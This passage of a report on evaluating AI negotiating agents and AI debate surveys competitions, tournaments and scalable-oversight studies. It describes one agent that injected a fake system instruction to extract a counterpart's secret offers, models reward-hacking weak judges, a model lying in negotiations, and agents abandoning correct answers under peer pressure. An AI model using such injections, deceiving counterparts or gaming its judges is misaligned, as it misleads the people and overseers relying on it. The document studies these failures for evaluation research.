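People can also be too anxious to please. In 2008, Jared Curhan, Margaret Neale and colleagues had pairs negotiate a job offer in a simulated company, which they described as egalitarian to some pairs and hierarchical to others. The pairs in the egalitarian company had better relationships afterwards, but their deals were worth less in total. This is probably because people who put the relationship first play down what they want, so the other side never learns their priorities. For example, a tenant who politely says that some repairs would be fine misses out on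 20 points that the landlord could have provided by giving up 5.

A tester can check whether language models follow the human pattern by varying two instructions independently. The first says that the counterpart's result also matters to the principal, and the second tells the agent to hold out for 65 points until the last two rounds. If the models follow the pattern, the first instruction should raise joint gains mainly when the agents also have the second.

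### Warm and dominant instructions

The largest study of how instructions affect negotiating agents is a competition run from MIT, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Entrants wrote instructions for an agent that could negotiate in any role. All the agents used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came mainly from the instructions. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated a job contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair, each meeting every other agent in both roles. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations.

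GPT-4.5 rated the instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing understanding of the counterpart's needs, while dominance meant arguing firmly for one's own. Instructions could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a random fifth of the instructions, and the two sets of ratings agreed fairly well (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

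The researchers then fitted this equation to each outcome:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error.

Here β₁ estimates how much the outcome changes with each extra point of warmth when dominance stays the same. The regression was fitted once to all negotiations and once to only those that ended in a deal. The table shows the estimated difference in an agent's own result for a 20-point difference in warmth or dominance.

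| Negotiation | Ended in a deal | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | +$2.40 | −$2.40 | +$0.20* |
| Chair | 68% | +$1.20 | −$0.40* | +$1.60 |
| Job contract | 69% | +45 points | −13 points | +11 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | +90 points | −36 points | +4 points* |

\* Could be due to chance.

Warm agents did better overall but usually got less from the deals they closed. In the rental contract negotiations, for example, a deal was worth about 2,700 points to each side on average, while failing to reach one was worth 500. Judging by the extra value created, agents whose instructions were 20 points warmer reached about five more deals per 100 negotiations. Those deals added roughly 100 points per negotiation, far more than the agents lost through slightly worse terms.

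This advantage depends on how many points agents get when talks fail, and on how often that happens. If ending without a deal had been worth 2,500 points instead of 500, the same behaviour would have left warm agents slightly worse off than cold ones. About a third of the final-round negotiations ended without a deal, but many newer models reach one more than 95% of the time, so there are fewer failures for warmth to prevent.

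Warm agents' lower average in completed deals doesn't prove that they conceded more. Suppose a cold agent closes six deals worth 3,000 points each. A warm agent closes the same six on the same terms, plus a seventh worth 2,000 with a difficult counterpart. Its average per deal is 2,857. Comparing averages across completed deals can therefore penalise an agent for closing difficult ones.

The extra value that warm agents created also came from reaching more deals. Among completed deals, warmth had no clear effect on the combined score. But combined scores in the job negotiation hardly varied, averaging about 4,290 points with a standard deviation of 87, so that scenario can't show much about which agents find better trades.

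Dual concern theory suggests that warmth should help more when an agent is also firm. The researchers tested this by adding the product of warmth and dominance to their equation, and found almost no sign of the effect. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because an agent can be dominant without being firm, for example by arguing forcefully and then giving in.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the study's publication in the journal PNAS, describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that had instructions to use ruthless tactics. Its counterparts often walked away, so it struggled to gain much. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport, but also to use everything it learned from listening to get the most out of the deal. It did well on agreements, its own score and joint value.

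Two other agents did well for reasons unrelated to warmth. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its objectives, the importance of each issue and its walkaway point before each negotiation. "Inject+Voss" sent its counterpart a message that looked like a system instruction and asked for a list of the counterpart's planned offers, including the final one. It gained a large share of the value but ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. A score that counts gains from such tricks partly measures how easily other agents reveal secrets.

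### What the competition can show

Because every agent met every other, warm agents can't have done better just by drawing easier opponents. But warmth wasn't assigned at random. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written clearer or more careful ones, and that clarity or care may have produced the better results. To test the effect of warmth itself, a tester should add friendly language to a random half of the existing instructions and leave the rest unchanged.

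The effects were also small compared with other sources of variation. In the rental contract, warmth and dominance together explained about 1% of the variation in points between individual negotiations. An effect of that size can still matter to a company that negotiates thousands of contracts, but it does little to predict how any one conversation will go.

The satisfaction ratings need more caution, because the agents themselves filled in the Subjective Value Inventory. To check such ratings, the researchers gave an AI transcripts of negotiations after which people had completed the questionnaire, and had it answer from each person's position. The AI's answers had a correlation of 0.576 with the people's own across 228 cases, so they accounted for about a third of the variation in the people's ratings. This suggests that an AI can partly predict how a person would feel, but it doesn't show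 that the agents were satisfied or that people would have liked the warm agents.

The ratings also contained little information beyond whether the agents had reached a deal. In the rental contract, agents rated completed deals at about 5.65 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The overall average implies that they rated failed talks at about 2.3. Among completed deals, a 20-point difference in warmth changed the rating by less than 0.01. Warm agents therefore received higher ratings from their counterparts almost entirely because they reached more deals.

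### Comparing models under the same instructions

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament that gave five models the same instructions, the reverse of the MIT competition. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models in December 2026. The article names neither the models nor the winner, but its numbers match those of the tournament, which a mostly Yale-based team published in April. If the two are the same work, the "leading models" date from 2025.

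The table shows the average share of the available gains that each model captured, counting failed talks as zero.

| Model | As buyer | As seller | Average of both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% | 37.9% |

o3 succeeded as a seller partly because it opened high, at about three times its minimum on average, while the other models started at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any of them, giving up 55% of its remaining margin per round, so a tester who looked only at concession rates would have called it the softest seller. With a minimum of $100, o3 would open at $304 and then ask for about $192, close to where the other models started.

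As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its offers faster than any other model and ended its talks soonest. It got the smallest share of the gains and, despite its quick concessions, reached the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues argue that a buyer who concedes quickly reveals how much it is willing to pay. This is plausible, but the five models differ in too many ways to tell which behaviour caused the result. As a seller, Flash did about as well as GPT-4.1, so its weakness as a buyer didn't come from a general tendency to give in.

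The shared instructions may also have favoured some models. They advised every agent to open aggressively and make smaller concessions as the talks went on. Some of o3's advantage may therefore reflect how well it followed this advice rather than how it would bargain without it.

Because each negotiation was over a single price, these scores mostly show who got the larger share. *PieArena* also measures joint value, by having each model negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 created significantly more joint value than pairs of business students, who averaged 87% of the maximum. Claude Opus 4.5 created significantly less, at 80%, although it was among the leading models at winning a share in competitive negotiations with several issues.

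When the researchers had the models track the other side's preferences and plan each round, no model did significantly worse than the students, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90%. GPT-5, which already did better than the students, hardly changed. These steps seem to help most when a model doesn't already do them on its own.

In other negotiations, GPT-5 faced the students directly. It took an average of 60.3% of the gains when they bargained over the price of a property, in a balanced set of 68 sessions. GPT-5 was always the buyer and the students were always the sellers, so the role may explain part of the difference. In a job negotiation with several issues, the researchers assigned roles at random. The students took 53.8% and GPT-5 46.2% in 40 sessions, a difference that could be due to chance. The students had also just been coached on this kind of negotiation. The two results therefore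 don't show whether GPT-5 is better at haggling than at trading across issues.

### What training rewards

Training can change an agent more deeply than instructions can, but the result depends on what the training rewards. For example, Lewis and colleagues rewarded an early network only for its own points. The network left its human partners with fewer points but gained no more itself.

Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high reward. The program ran each negotiation eight times and reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

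The reward had two parts. A model could earn up to 1.5 points for using the negotiation commands correctly and not contradicting its earlier decisions. Accepting a worse offer than one it had refused, for example, counted as a contradiction. The model could earn up to 1 more point for its share of the gains, but it got none of this if it walked away or agreed to a loss.

The first stage made the models more demanding, but its effect on joint gains depended on the model and the role. These figures are for negotiations with GPT-4.1 in which both sides could gain:

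- As a buyer, the 8-billion-parameter model went from agreeing 53.5% of the time to 69.8%, and its share of the gains in those deals rose from 22.4% to 40.8%. Counting failed talks as zero, it captured about 28% of the available gains instead of 12%. GPT-4.1 still captured about 41%, so almost all of the improvement went to the trained model.
- As a seller, the 14-billion-parameter model took a much larger share of each deal, but its agreement rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Even if its share was 68%, the highest for sellers in any price range, it captured only about 34% of the available gains, compared with 38% before. GPT-4.1's part fell from 59% to less than 23%, so both sides lost.

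The second stage, reinforcement learning, largely undid the effects of the first, imitation. The larger model as seller agreed 99.0% of the time but took only 40.2% of the gains, almost the same as before any training. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. When a good deal exists, even a poor deal earns more than walking away, so the model learns to make a deal. When no acceptable deal exists, refusing and accepting a loss both earn zero, so the model has little reason to learn to tell them apart. In such cases, the smaller model as seller agreed to a loss-making deal with the unfamiliar o3-mini 4.0% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

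Bergemann and colleagues suggest a penalty for deals below the reservation value. In the rental negotiation, a landlord with a reservation value of 75 who signs the 70/70 deal would score −5 instead of zero. They also suggest training against several opponents, since an agent trained against only one may learn habits that work only against that model.

Training on social goals uses a judge's score instead of payoffs. In SOTOPIA-π, the model learned first from GPT-4's conversations, then from conversations with itself in which GPT-4 rated a character highly for achieving its goal. The training raised the model's goal scores, but a character's score can rise because it found a solution that helps both characters or because the other character gave in. To find out which happened, a tester should pair the model with the same untrained partner before and after training and compare both characters'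 scores.

Two copies of a model can also deliberate as personas with opposed views, write a joint solution and receive the same reward for it from a judge. This removes the incentive to beat the other side, but both copies can then earn a high reward for a pleasant compromise that gives neither persona what matters most to them. Giving each persona a private table of points, which the judge doesn't see, would show whether both gained.

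When a game's payoffs are known, the choice of reward determines which deal agents are trained to prefer. In the rental, a landlord rewarded for its own gain should prefer the lopsided trade to the even one. A landlord rewarded for the sum of both sides' gains has no reason to prefer either, because the sum is the same for both trades. The Nash product is higher for the even trade, so rewarding it may be a better way to train agents to cooperate. However, a principal who wants the largest share may not want such an agent.

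### Designing a fair comparison

To separate the effects of models and instructions, a tester needs to combine every model with every set of instructions. Anthropic did something similar in *Project Swap* (2026). After Claude agents exchanged books for Anthropic employees, the researchers re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This may not hold elsewhere, since the result depends on how much the models vary and how much the instructions vary.

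With three models and three sets of instructions, the rental test has nine agents. Each should play every other as both landlord and tenant, which makes 72 pairings. If each pairing plays all 12 versions of the rental twice, so that each side opens once, there are 1,728 games in total and each agent plays 384. The MIT researchers found that their rankings settled after about 200 negotiations per agent, so 384 should be enough to compare agents whose results differ clearly.

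The role swaps are essential. In the Yale tournament, the average seller captured 59% of the gains and the average buyer 35%. That 24-percentage-point gap is larger than the 22-point gap between the best and worst models across both roles. A tester who made o3 the buyer and Gemini 2.5 Flash the seller in every game could have concluded that Flash was better.

If some games are missing or the roles are uneven, a statistical model can correct for it. *PieArena* estimates a skill for each agent from this equation:

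expected share = logistic(skill difference + first-speaker effect + role effect),

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Suppose the landlord's role is worth 0.4 and the first speaker has no advantage. Two equally skilled agents would then split the gains 60/40 in the landlord's favour. A landlord who gets only 55% is the weaker negotiator, and should expect about 45% in a neutral role. The correction works only if each agent has played enough games in each role, and it ranks agents by their share of the gains rather than by how much the two sides gained together.

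The tester should also publish the result for each pairing, so readers can see whether an agent does well against everyone or only against weak opponents. For example, as a seller, o3 took 88.4% of the gains in its deals with Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% in deals with a copy of itself.

Results also vary with the scenario, so a comparison based on only one could easily be misleading. In the Yale tournament, Flash as a buyer captured 17% of the gains when its limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when its limit was in the highest fifth, while o3's share stayed between 44% and 50%. In *PieArena*, a model judge found that o4-mini-high lied in 6.4% of cases when negotiating several issues and 46.8% when haggling over one price.

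The tester should report results both with and without failed talks. Suppose a warm agent agrees in 90% of its games and averages 35 points per deal, while a cold one agrees in 60% and averages 45. If failed talks count as zero, the warm agent averages 31.5 points per game and the cold one 27. The warm agent is better for a principal who needs many agreements, but the cold one may be better for a principal who can easily keep looking for other partners.

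Playing more games doesn't make a small set of agents more representative. The 197 agents in the MIT final played 115,836 games, but there are still only 197 sets of instructions to compare when studying the effect of warmth. The researchers allowed for this by treating results from the same agent as related when they calculated margins of error. A study with two warm agents and two cold ones could include a million games and still not show whether a difference in results came from warmth or from something else in those four sets of instructions.

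## Measuring debates, where one side's win is the other's loss

Suppose a landlord and a tenant are arguing before an arbitrator about why the boiler in the flat failed. If it was old, the landlord pays for the $600 repair, and if the tenant misused it, the tenant pays. One side's saving is the other's loss, so a test of this kind of debate can't score joint progress. Instead, it compares how often the arbitrator gets the cause right with and without the debate.

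AI researchers also use "debate" to mean multi-agent debate, in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. For example, three models might advise the tenant on whether the lease makes the landlord responsible for the boiler. The models usually share the goal of answering correctly, so none loses when another changes its answer. The tester needs to find out whether the revisions make the answers better or only more alike.

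### Why lying should be harder than refuting

Irving and colleagues expected honesty to win because a liar has to keep every statement consistent with the facts, while an opponent needs to find only one flaw and show it to the judge. In one of their examples, two debaters can see a photograph that the judge can't. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat and points out its green eye. Bob claims it shows a dog and that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge.

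A debate can settle a large question with a small check because it follows only the disputed part of the argument. Suppose the landlord claims that 64 repair receipts add up to $9,400, and the arbitrator has time to look at only one. The landlord must also split this total between the first 32 receipts and the last 32. If the total is false, at least one of the two subtotals must be false, and the tenant points to a false one. They split that half the same way, and after six rounds one receipt remains for the arbitrator to check.

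Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count prime numbers. They also prove that, with perfect play, a judge who can check only simple steps could decide any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that computers can solve with limited memory. In practice, debaters don't play perfectly and human judges make mistakes.

In a small test, two programs, one honest and one lying, debated which digit a picture showed. They took turns revealing pixels, six in total, to an image classifier that acted as the judge. When given six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the lying program had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't. This difference is one reason to make debaters commit to an answer.

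### Choosing a baseline for the judge

The judge's accuracy after a debate means little on its own, since the judge may have known the answer already. Researchers therefore compare it with an unaided judge's accuracy and with accuracy after consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer. In the usual version, the model argues for the wrong answer half the time. If judges are more accurate with debate than unaided, but no more accurate than with consultancy, they probably benefited from extra information rather than from hearing two opposed sides.

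*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Each question had two possible answers, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
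| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% or more |

Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected more persuasive arguments for the debaters, but less accurate when they did the same for the consultants. The debate result supports the claim about lying, at least for reading comprehension, because persuasion helped the debater with the true answer more than its opponent. However, the debaters could quote passages that a program verified, so much of the benefit may have come from giving judges evidence they lacked.

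Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this by adding tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, such as mathematics and logic problems. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It also beat the unaided judge when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but on the other tasks it had little or no advantage over the judge alone.

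Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat if the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time, so the researchers also let the model choose its answer. A judge who heard only the consultant was equally convinced whether the consultant's choice was right or wrong. A judge who also heard an opponent was better at rejecting wrong choices, but accepted slightly fewer correct ones.

### Trials with newer models and human judges

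*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when an opponent helps a judge that already has all the information. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a critic commented on it and was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves everything has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

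Under the main instructions, the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of the five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. Further rounds of argument after a single critique added almost nothing, so a tester should include a version with only one critique.

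Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who already believed something false might not be persuadable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

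Chance alone would not easily explain the rise in accuracy after debate. But the people in the debate condition happened to start well below 50%, so some of the gain may have come from people who guessed badly at first and then guessed again. Their final accuracy was about nine points higher than with consultancy, but with only about 80 to 90 people in each condition, that gap could be due to chance. The experiment is encouraging, but it doesn't show that debate makes people reliable judges.

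Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small Gemma 3 model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges already answered most questions correctly without debate, so it could not improve their accuracy much.

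The averages can also hide opposite effects. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a correct belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4%. When they gave it a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. Debate strengthened whatever belief the judge started with, although overall accuracy hardly changed. A tester should therefore report separately how often debate corrects judges who start out wrong and how often it misleads those who start out right.

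The results also depend on the topic and the judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate beat consultancy with both human and language-model judges. Model judges with human personas reached 78.5% accuracy when the debaters knew those personas.

### Training debaters and handling hidden flaws

Debate was originally meant to train models, and a debater trained against a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, the reward for an answer was the share of eight judgments that approved it. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share.

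Without the critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so approval kept rising while accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and the peak lasted through much more training. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so a debater's win rate can't be used as evidence that it is right.

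Another weakness is that the halving method requires a debater to know which half contains the error, as the tenant must in the receipts example. A dishonest debater can break a claim into steps so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. This obfuscated arguments problem also arose in earlier experiments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address it by giving the two sides different jobs:

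1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that smaller claim in the same way.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice can't show that any of his probabilities is wrong, he wins.

This makes Alice's job harder when she is right. Suppose her argument has 100 independent steps and fails if any one is false. If each step is 99.9% likely to be true, the whole argument is about 90% likely to hold, but at 99% per step, this drops to 37%. Nobody can reliably estimate such small differences, so the protocol can reject the argument even when it is correct. Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion stays the same when the probabilities change slightly.

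Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error that the definition of stability had caused in the main theorem. These results are about ideal play, so they don't show that trained models would behave this way.

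### When models exchange answers

A 2023 paper by Yilun Du and colleagues, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, popularized multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model first answer a question independently. Each then receives every copy's answer and reasoning, including its own, and writes a new answer. After a few rounds, the majority answer becomes the group's answer.

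Part of the benefit comes from the vote rather than the discussion. If three agents make different mistakes, a vote can correct one agent's error without the agents reading each other's arguments. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), Choi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debating and answering independently when both used the same method to combine answers. Their 2025 paper, *Debate or Vote*, attributes most of the reported gains to majority voting.

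Agents can talk and move closer to agreement without becoming more accurate. Suppose two of three agents are right, and each then copies an agent chosen at random. On average, two will still be right afterwards, even though the group may be closer to unanimity.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested groups of three copies of a small open model. They compared debate with a vote on the initial answers and with reflection, in which each agent reconsidered its answer for as many rounds as in the debate, but without seeing the others' answers.

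| Model | Accuracy, debate minus initial vote | Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points (could be due to chance) | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

The small gain in accuracy also required four times as many answers. Three agents that answer once and revise three times produce 12 answers, while the initial vote used only three. The debate should therefore be compared with a vote on 12 independent answers.

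The agents' agreement also became weaker evidence that they were right. Batra and colleagues calculated how many independent voters a group of three was worth, using 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. The group is worth three voters if the agents' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, the three were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters after 12 rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection.

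### Measuring changes of answer

To see why a debate helps or fails, a tester can count how often agents switch from a wrong answer to a right one and how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose three agents each answer 100 questions and 210 of their 300 answers are right. After debate, 27 of the 90 wrong answers have become right (30%) and 21 of the 210 right answers have become wrong (10%), so accuracy rises from 70% to 72%.

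With the same two rates, agents that started at 80% would fall to 78%, because they have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. If c is the rate of wrong-to-right changes and e the rate of right-to-wrong changes, debate improves the agents' average accuracy only if they start below

c / (c + e).

Here that is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. A debate method that helps weak models can therefore harm stronger ones even if its rates stay the same.

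A tester needs to compare the group's accuracy after a debate with the accuracy of a vote on the same number of independent answers, as well as with the group's accuracy before the debate. Suppose the majority is right on 74 questions before the debate and 76 after it, which suggests that the debate helped. If a vote on 12 independent answers per agent group gets 77 right, the tester could have done better with the same number of answers and no discussion.

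It also matters why an agent changed its answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates changes that an agent makes when it simply reconsiders, changes that it makes after seeing only its peers' answers, and changes that require their reasoning. A tester can run each question in these three ways and record the least information that produced the change. In the invented example, the 48 changes might divide like this:

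| What was enough to change the answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider | 6 | 4 |
| The peers' answers without reasons | 8 | 12 |
| The peers' answers with reasons | 13 | 5 |

In the 20 cases where seeing the others' answers was enough, the agents reached agreement without new reasons, and this copying did more harm than good. The reasons themselves did more good than harm. A tester who counted only the total, a net gain of six right answers, would have missed the harm from copying.

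In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, majority-vote accuracy was 77.35% whether or not the agents saw their peers' full reasoning, though showing it used 57% more tokens (the pieces of text that models process). Good reasons may change individual answers without changing the group's decision.

The reasons an agent writes after changing its answer are a poor guide to what changed it. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Among the agents that changed their answers in debate, 49% to 65% already gave the answer they would later justify at length, compared with 13% to 35% during reflection. The agents often seemed to settle on an answer while reading and write the justification afterwards. The arguments could still have influenced them. In Qwen, the peers' reasoning had about twice as much influence as their bare answers.

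### Giving up correct answers

The most serious failure is a correct agent giving in to a wrong majority. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured this on four sets of questions, using a small Qwen model. In ordinary multi-agent debate, correct minorities gave in to a wrong majority in 23% to 51% of cases, depending on the question set, and wrong minorities adopted a correct majority's answer in 65% to 79%. Training agents to judge which peers to listen to cut the first rate to between 13% and 18% and raised the second to between 83% and 95%. It is essential to measure both rates, because an agent that never changes its answer would never give in to a wrong majority, but it would also never adopt a correct majority's answer.

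Averages can hide this problem when most majorities are right. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority were right at the end more than 97% of the time. A debate's success depended on whether the agents could overturn a wrong consensus, so the tester should report results separately for questions where the initial consensus is wrong.

Telling agents to care about being right doesn't seem to be enough to keep them from abandoning correct answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a test of instructions that promised a payoff for each correct answer. The instructions did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases such changes became more common.

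A mixture of models may help more. Carro and colleagues had panels of model judges discuss a debate after reading it, with some judges instructed to start from a true belief and others from a false one. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those in a wrong minority corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, correct minorities gave up their answer 11.1% of the time and wrong minorities corrected theirs 27.8% of the time. Panels of three showed the same pattern, but less clearly. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not help uniform panels.

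When judges in panels of three copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Among people, discussion after the debate left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 62%. If the aim is a correct verdict, it is usually safer to collect independent votes after the debate than to make the judges agree.

### Pairs with opposing personas

Some debates have no correct answer. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, October 2026) studied pairs of agents that discussed subjective choices, such as whether a manager should put a goal ahead of avoiding harm. Two copies of a model received opposing personas, talked for ten rounds, and each chose option A or B at the end of every turn. They were invited to change their minds if the other's arguments were good.

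The share of pairs that agreed at each turn followed a fairly simple pattern. Let b be the chance that a disagreeing pair agrees on the next turn, and a the chance that an agreeing pair separates. If all pairs start in disagreement, the share in agreement after t turns is

b/(a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^t).

With invented values of 0.3 for b and 0.1 for a, 30% of pairs agree after one turn, 48% after two and 69% after five, and the share levels off at 75%. The fitted curves missed the actual agreement rates by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 when the rate was assumed to be constant. Whether a pair agreed on one turn therefore helped predict whether it would agree on the next, even though the agents could see the whole conversation.

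The formula predicts how often pairs agree but not which view prevails, because it treats agreement on A and agreement on B as the same outcome. The study also doesn't report what made one persona win. Other experiments offer some clues. When Batra's groups started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. A peer's stated track record also influenced the agents more than its professional status did.

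A pair has no majority, so the choice of model may matter more. Ko and Geiping (2026) found in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that changes of position depended on which models were talking. Some models moved away from their assigned position, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), where agents debated the drafting of constitutions, two of six model families couldn't sustain an adversarial persona at all. To find out which arguments prevail, a tester should therefore give each model both personas and check that it can maintain both.

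The tester should also check that the agents really disagree at the start. The personas produced initial disagreement in only about 42% to 70% of the conversations that Simhi and colleagues ran, and some of those disagreements were doubtful. In one published example, the agents discussed whether to charge $200 an hour for solving world hunger. Both argued for charging from the first turn, although one labeled its choice as working for free. On the next turn they swapped labels but kept making the same case, so a tester who counted only the labels would record two changes of mind that the arguments don't show.

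### When a concession is a success

In a debate before a judge, a concession succeeds if it helps the judge reach the truth, even though the debater who makes it loses. A landlord who admits that the boiler was 20 years old helps the arbitrator. But if a tenant truthfully denies misusing the boiler and then gives in to a confident landlord, the arbitrator loses the only person who could correct the mistake.

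The debate format determines whether a tester can expect such admissions. When debaters have assigned sides, an early concession spoils the test, and Carro and colleagues required their debaters to keep to a consistent line of argument. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposed answer, so a tester can count how often the critic accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

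When an agent in a multi-agent debate switches from a wrong answer to a right one, its answer improves, but the switch is only a reliable success if the agent had a good reason for it. An agent that joins a correct majority just because it is the majority will also join an incorrect one. Giving up a correct answer is a failure, however reasonable the concession sounds.

An agent that gives in may not have changed its view. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer to questions that took two steps, such as identifying a country and then its capital. The researchers could still detect the correct intermediate fact in the internal activity of agents that gave in. Removing or hiding an agent's earlier answer also changed how often it gave in, from 8% to 89% for one small Qwen model. Testers should therefore keep each agent's previous answer visible to it, or report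 results with and without it. Simhi and colleagues similarly found that after agents changed their stated choice, their internal activity took several turns to resemble settled agreement, though the signal was too noisy to identify insincere concessions in individual conversations.

Where there is no correct answer, the tester can judge a concession by whether it follows the agent's instructions. One persona in that study was told to protect its resources unless it heard "a specific, concrete case" for giving them up. If the other agent makes such a case, yielding follows the instructions. If the other agent offers only a vague warning that greed might backfire, yielding is a failure, even if both agents end up agreeing.

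## Checking whom an agreement serves

An agent can do well on the goal as it understands it and still fail its principal. Suppose the tenant's agent in the rental mixes up two of the tenant's priorities, believing that a one-year lease is worth 40 points and full repairs only 10, when the reverse is true. The two agents agree on a middle rent, a one-year lease, no repairs and a July start. Under the tables they are using, the landlord gets 40 points and the tenant 70, and no other deal has a higher total. But under the tenant's true priorities, the tenant gets only 40, and the even trade would have given both sides 70.

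A test in which the tester writes the point tables can't detect a mismatch between an agent's goal and its principal's, because the tables make the two goals the same. Two agents can also serve both principals well at the expense of people outside the conversation. When agents act for real people, the tester should therefore also check how each principal ranks the possible outcomes, how large the gap is between the two principals, and how the agreement affects third parties.

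### The principal's own ranking

In Project Swap, published in September 2026, Anthropic had employees in six offices each bring in a book to give away. Participants chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Each participant's Claude agent then pitched, haggled and traded with the others on an open trading floor, so that everyone could take home a summer read they would enjoy.

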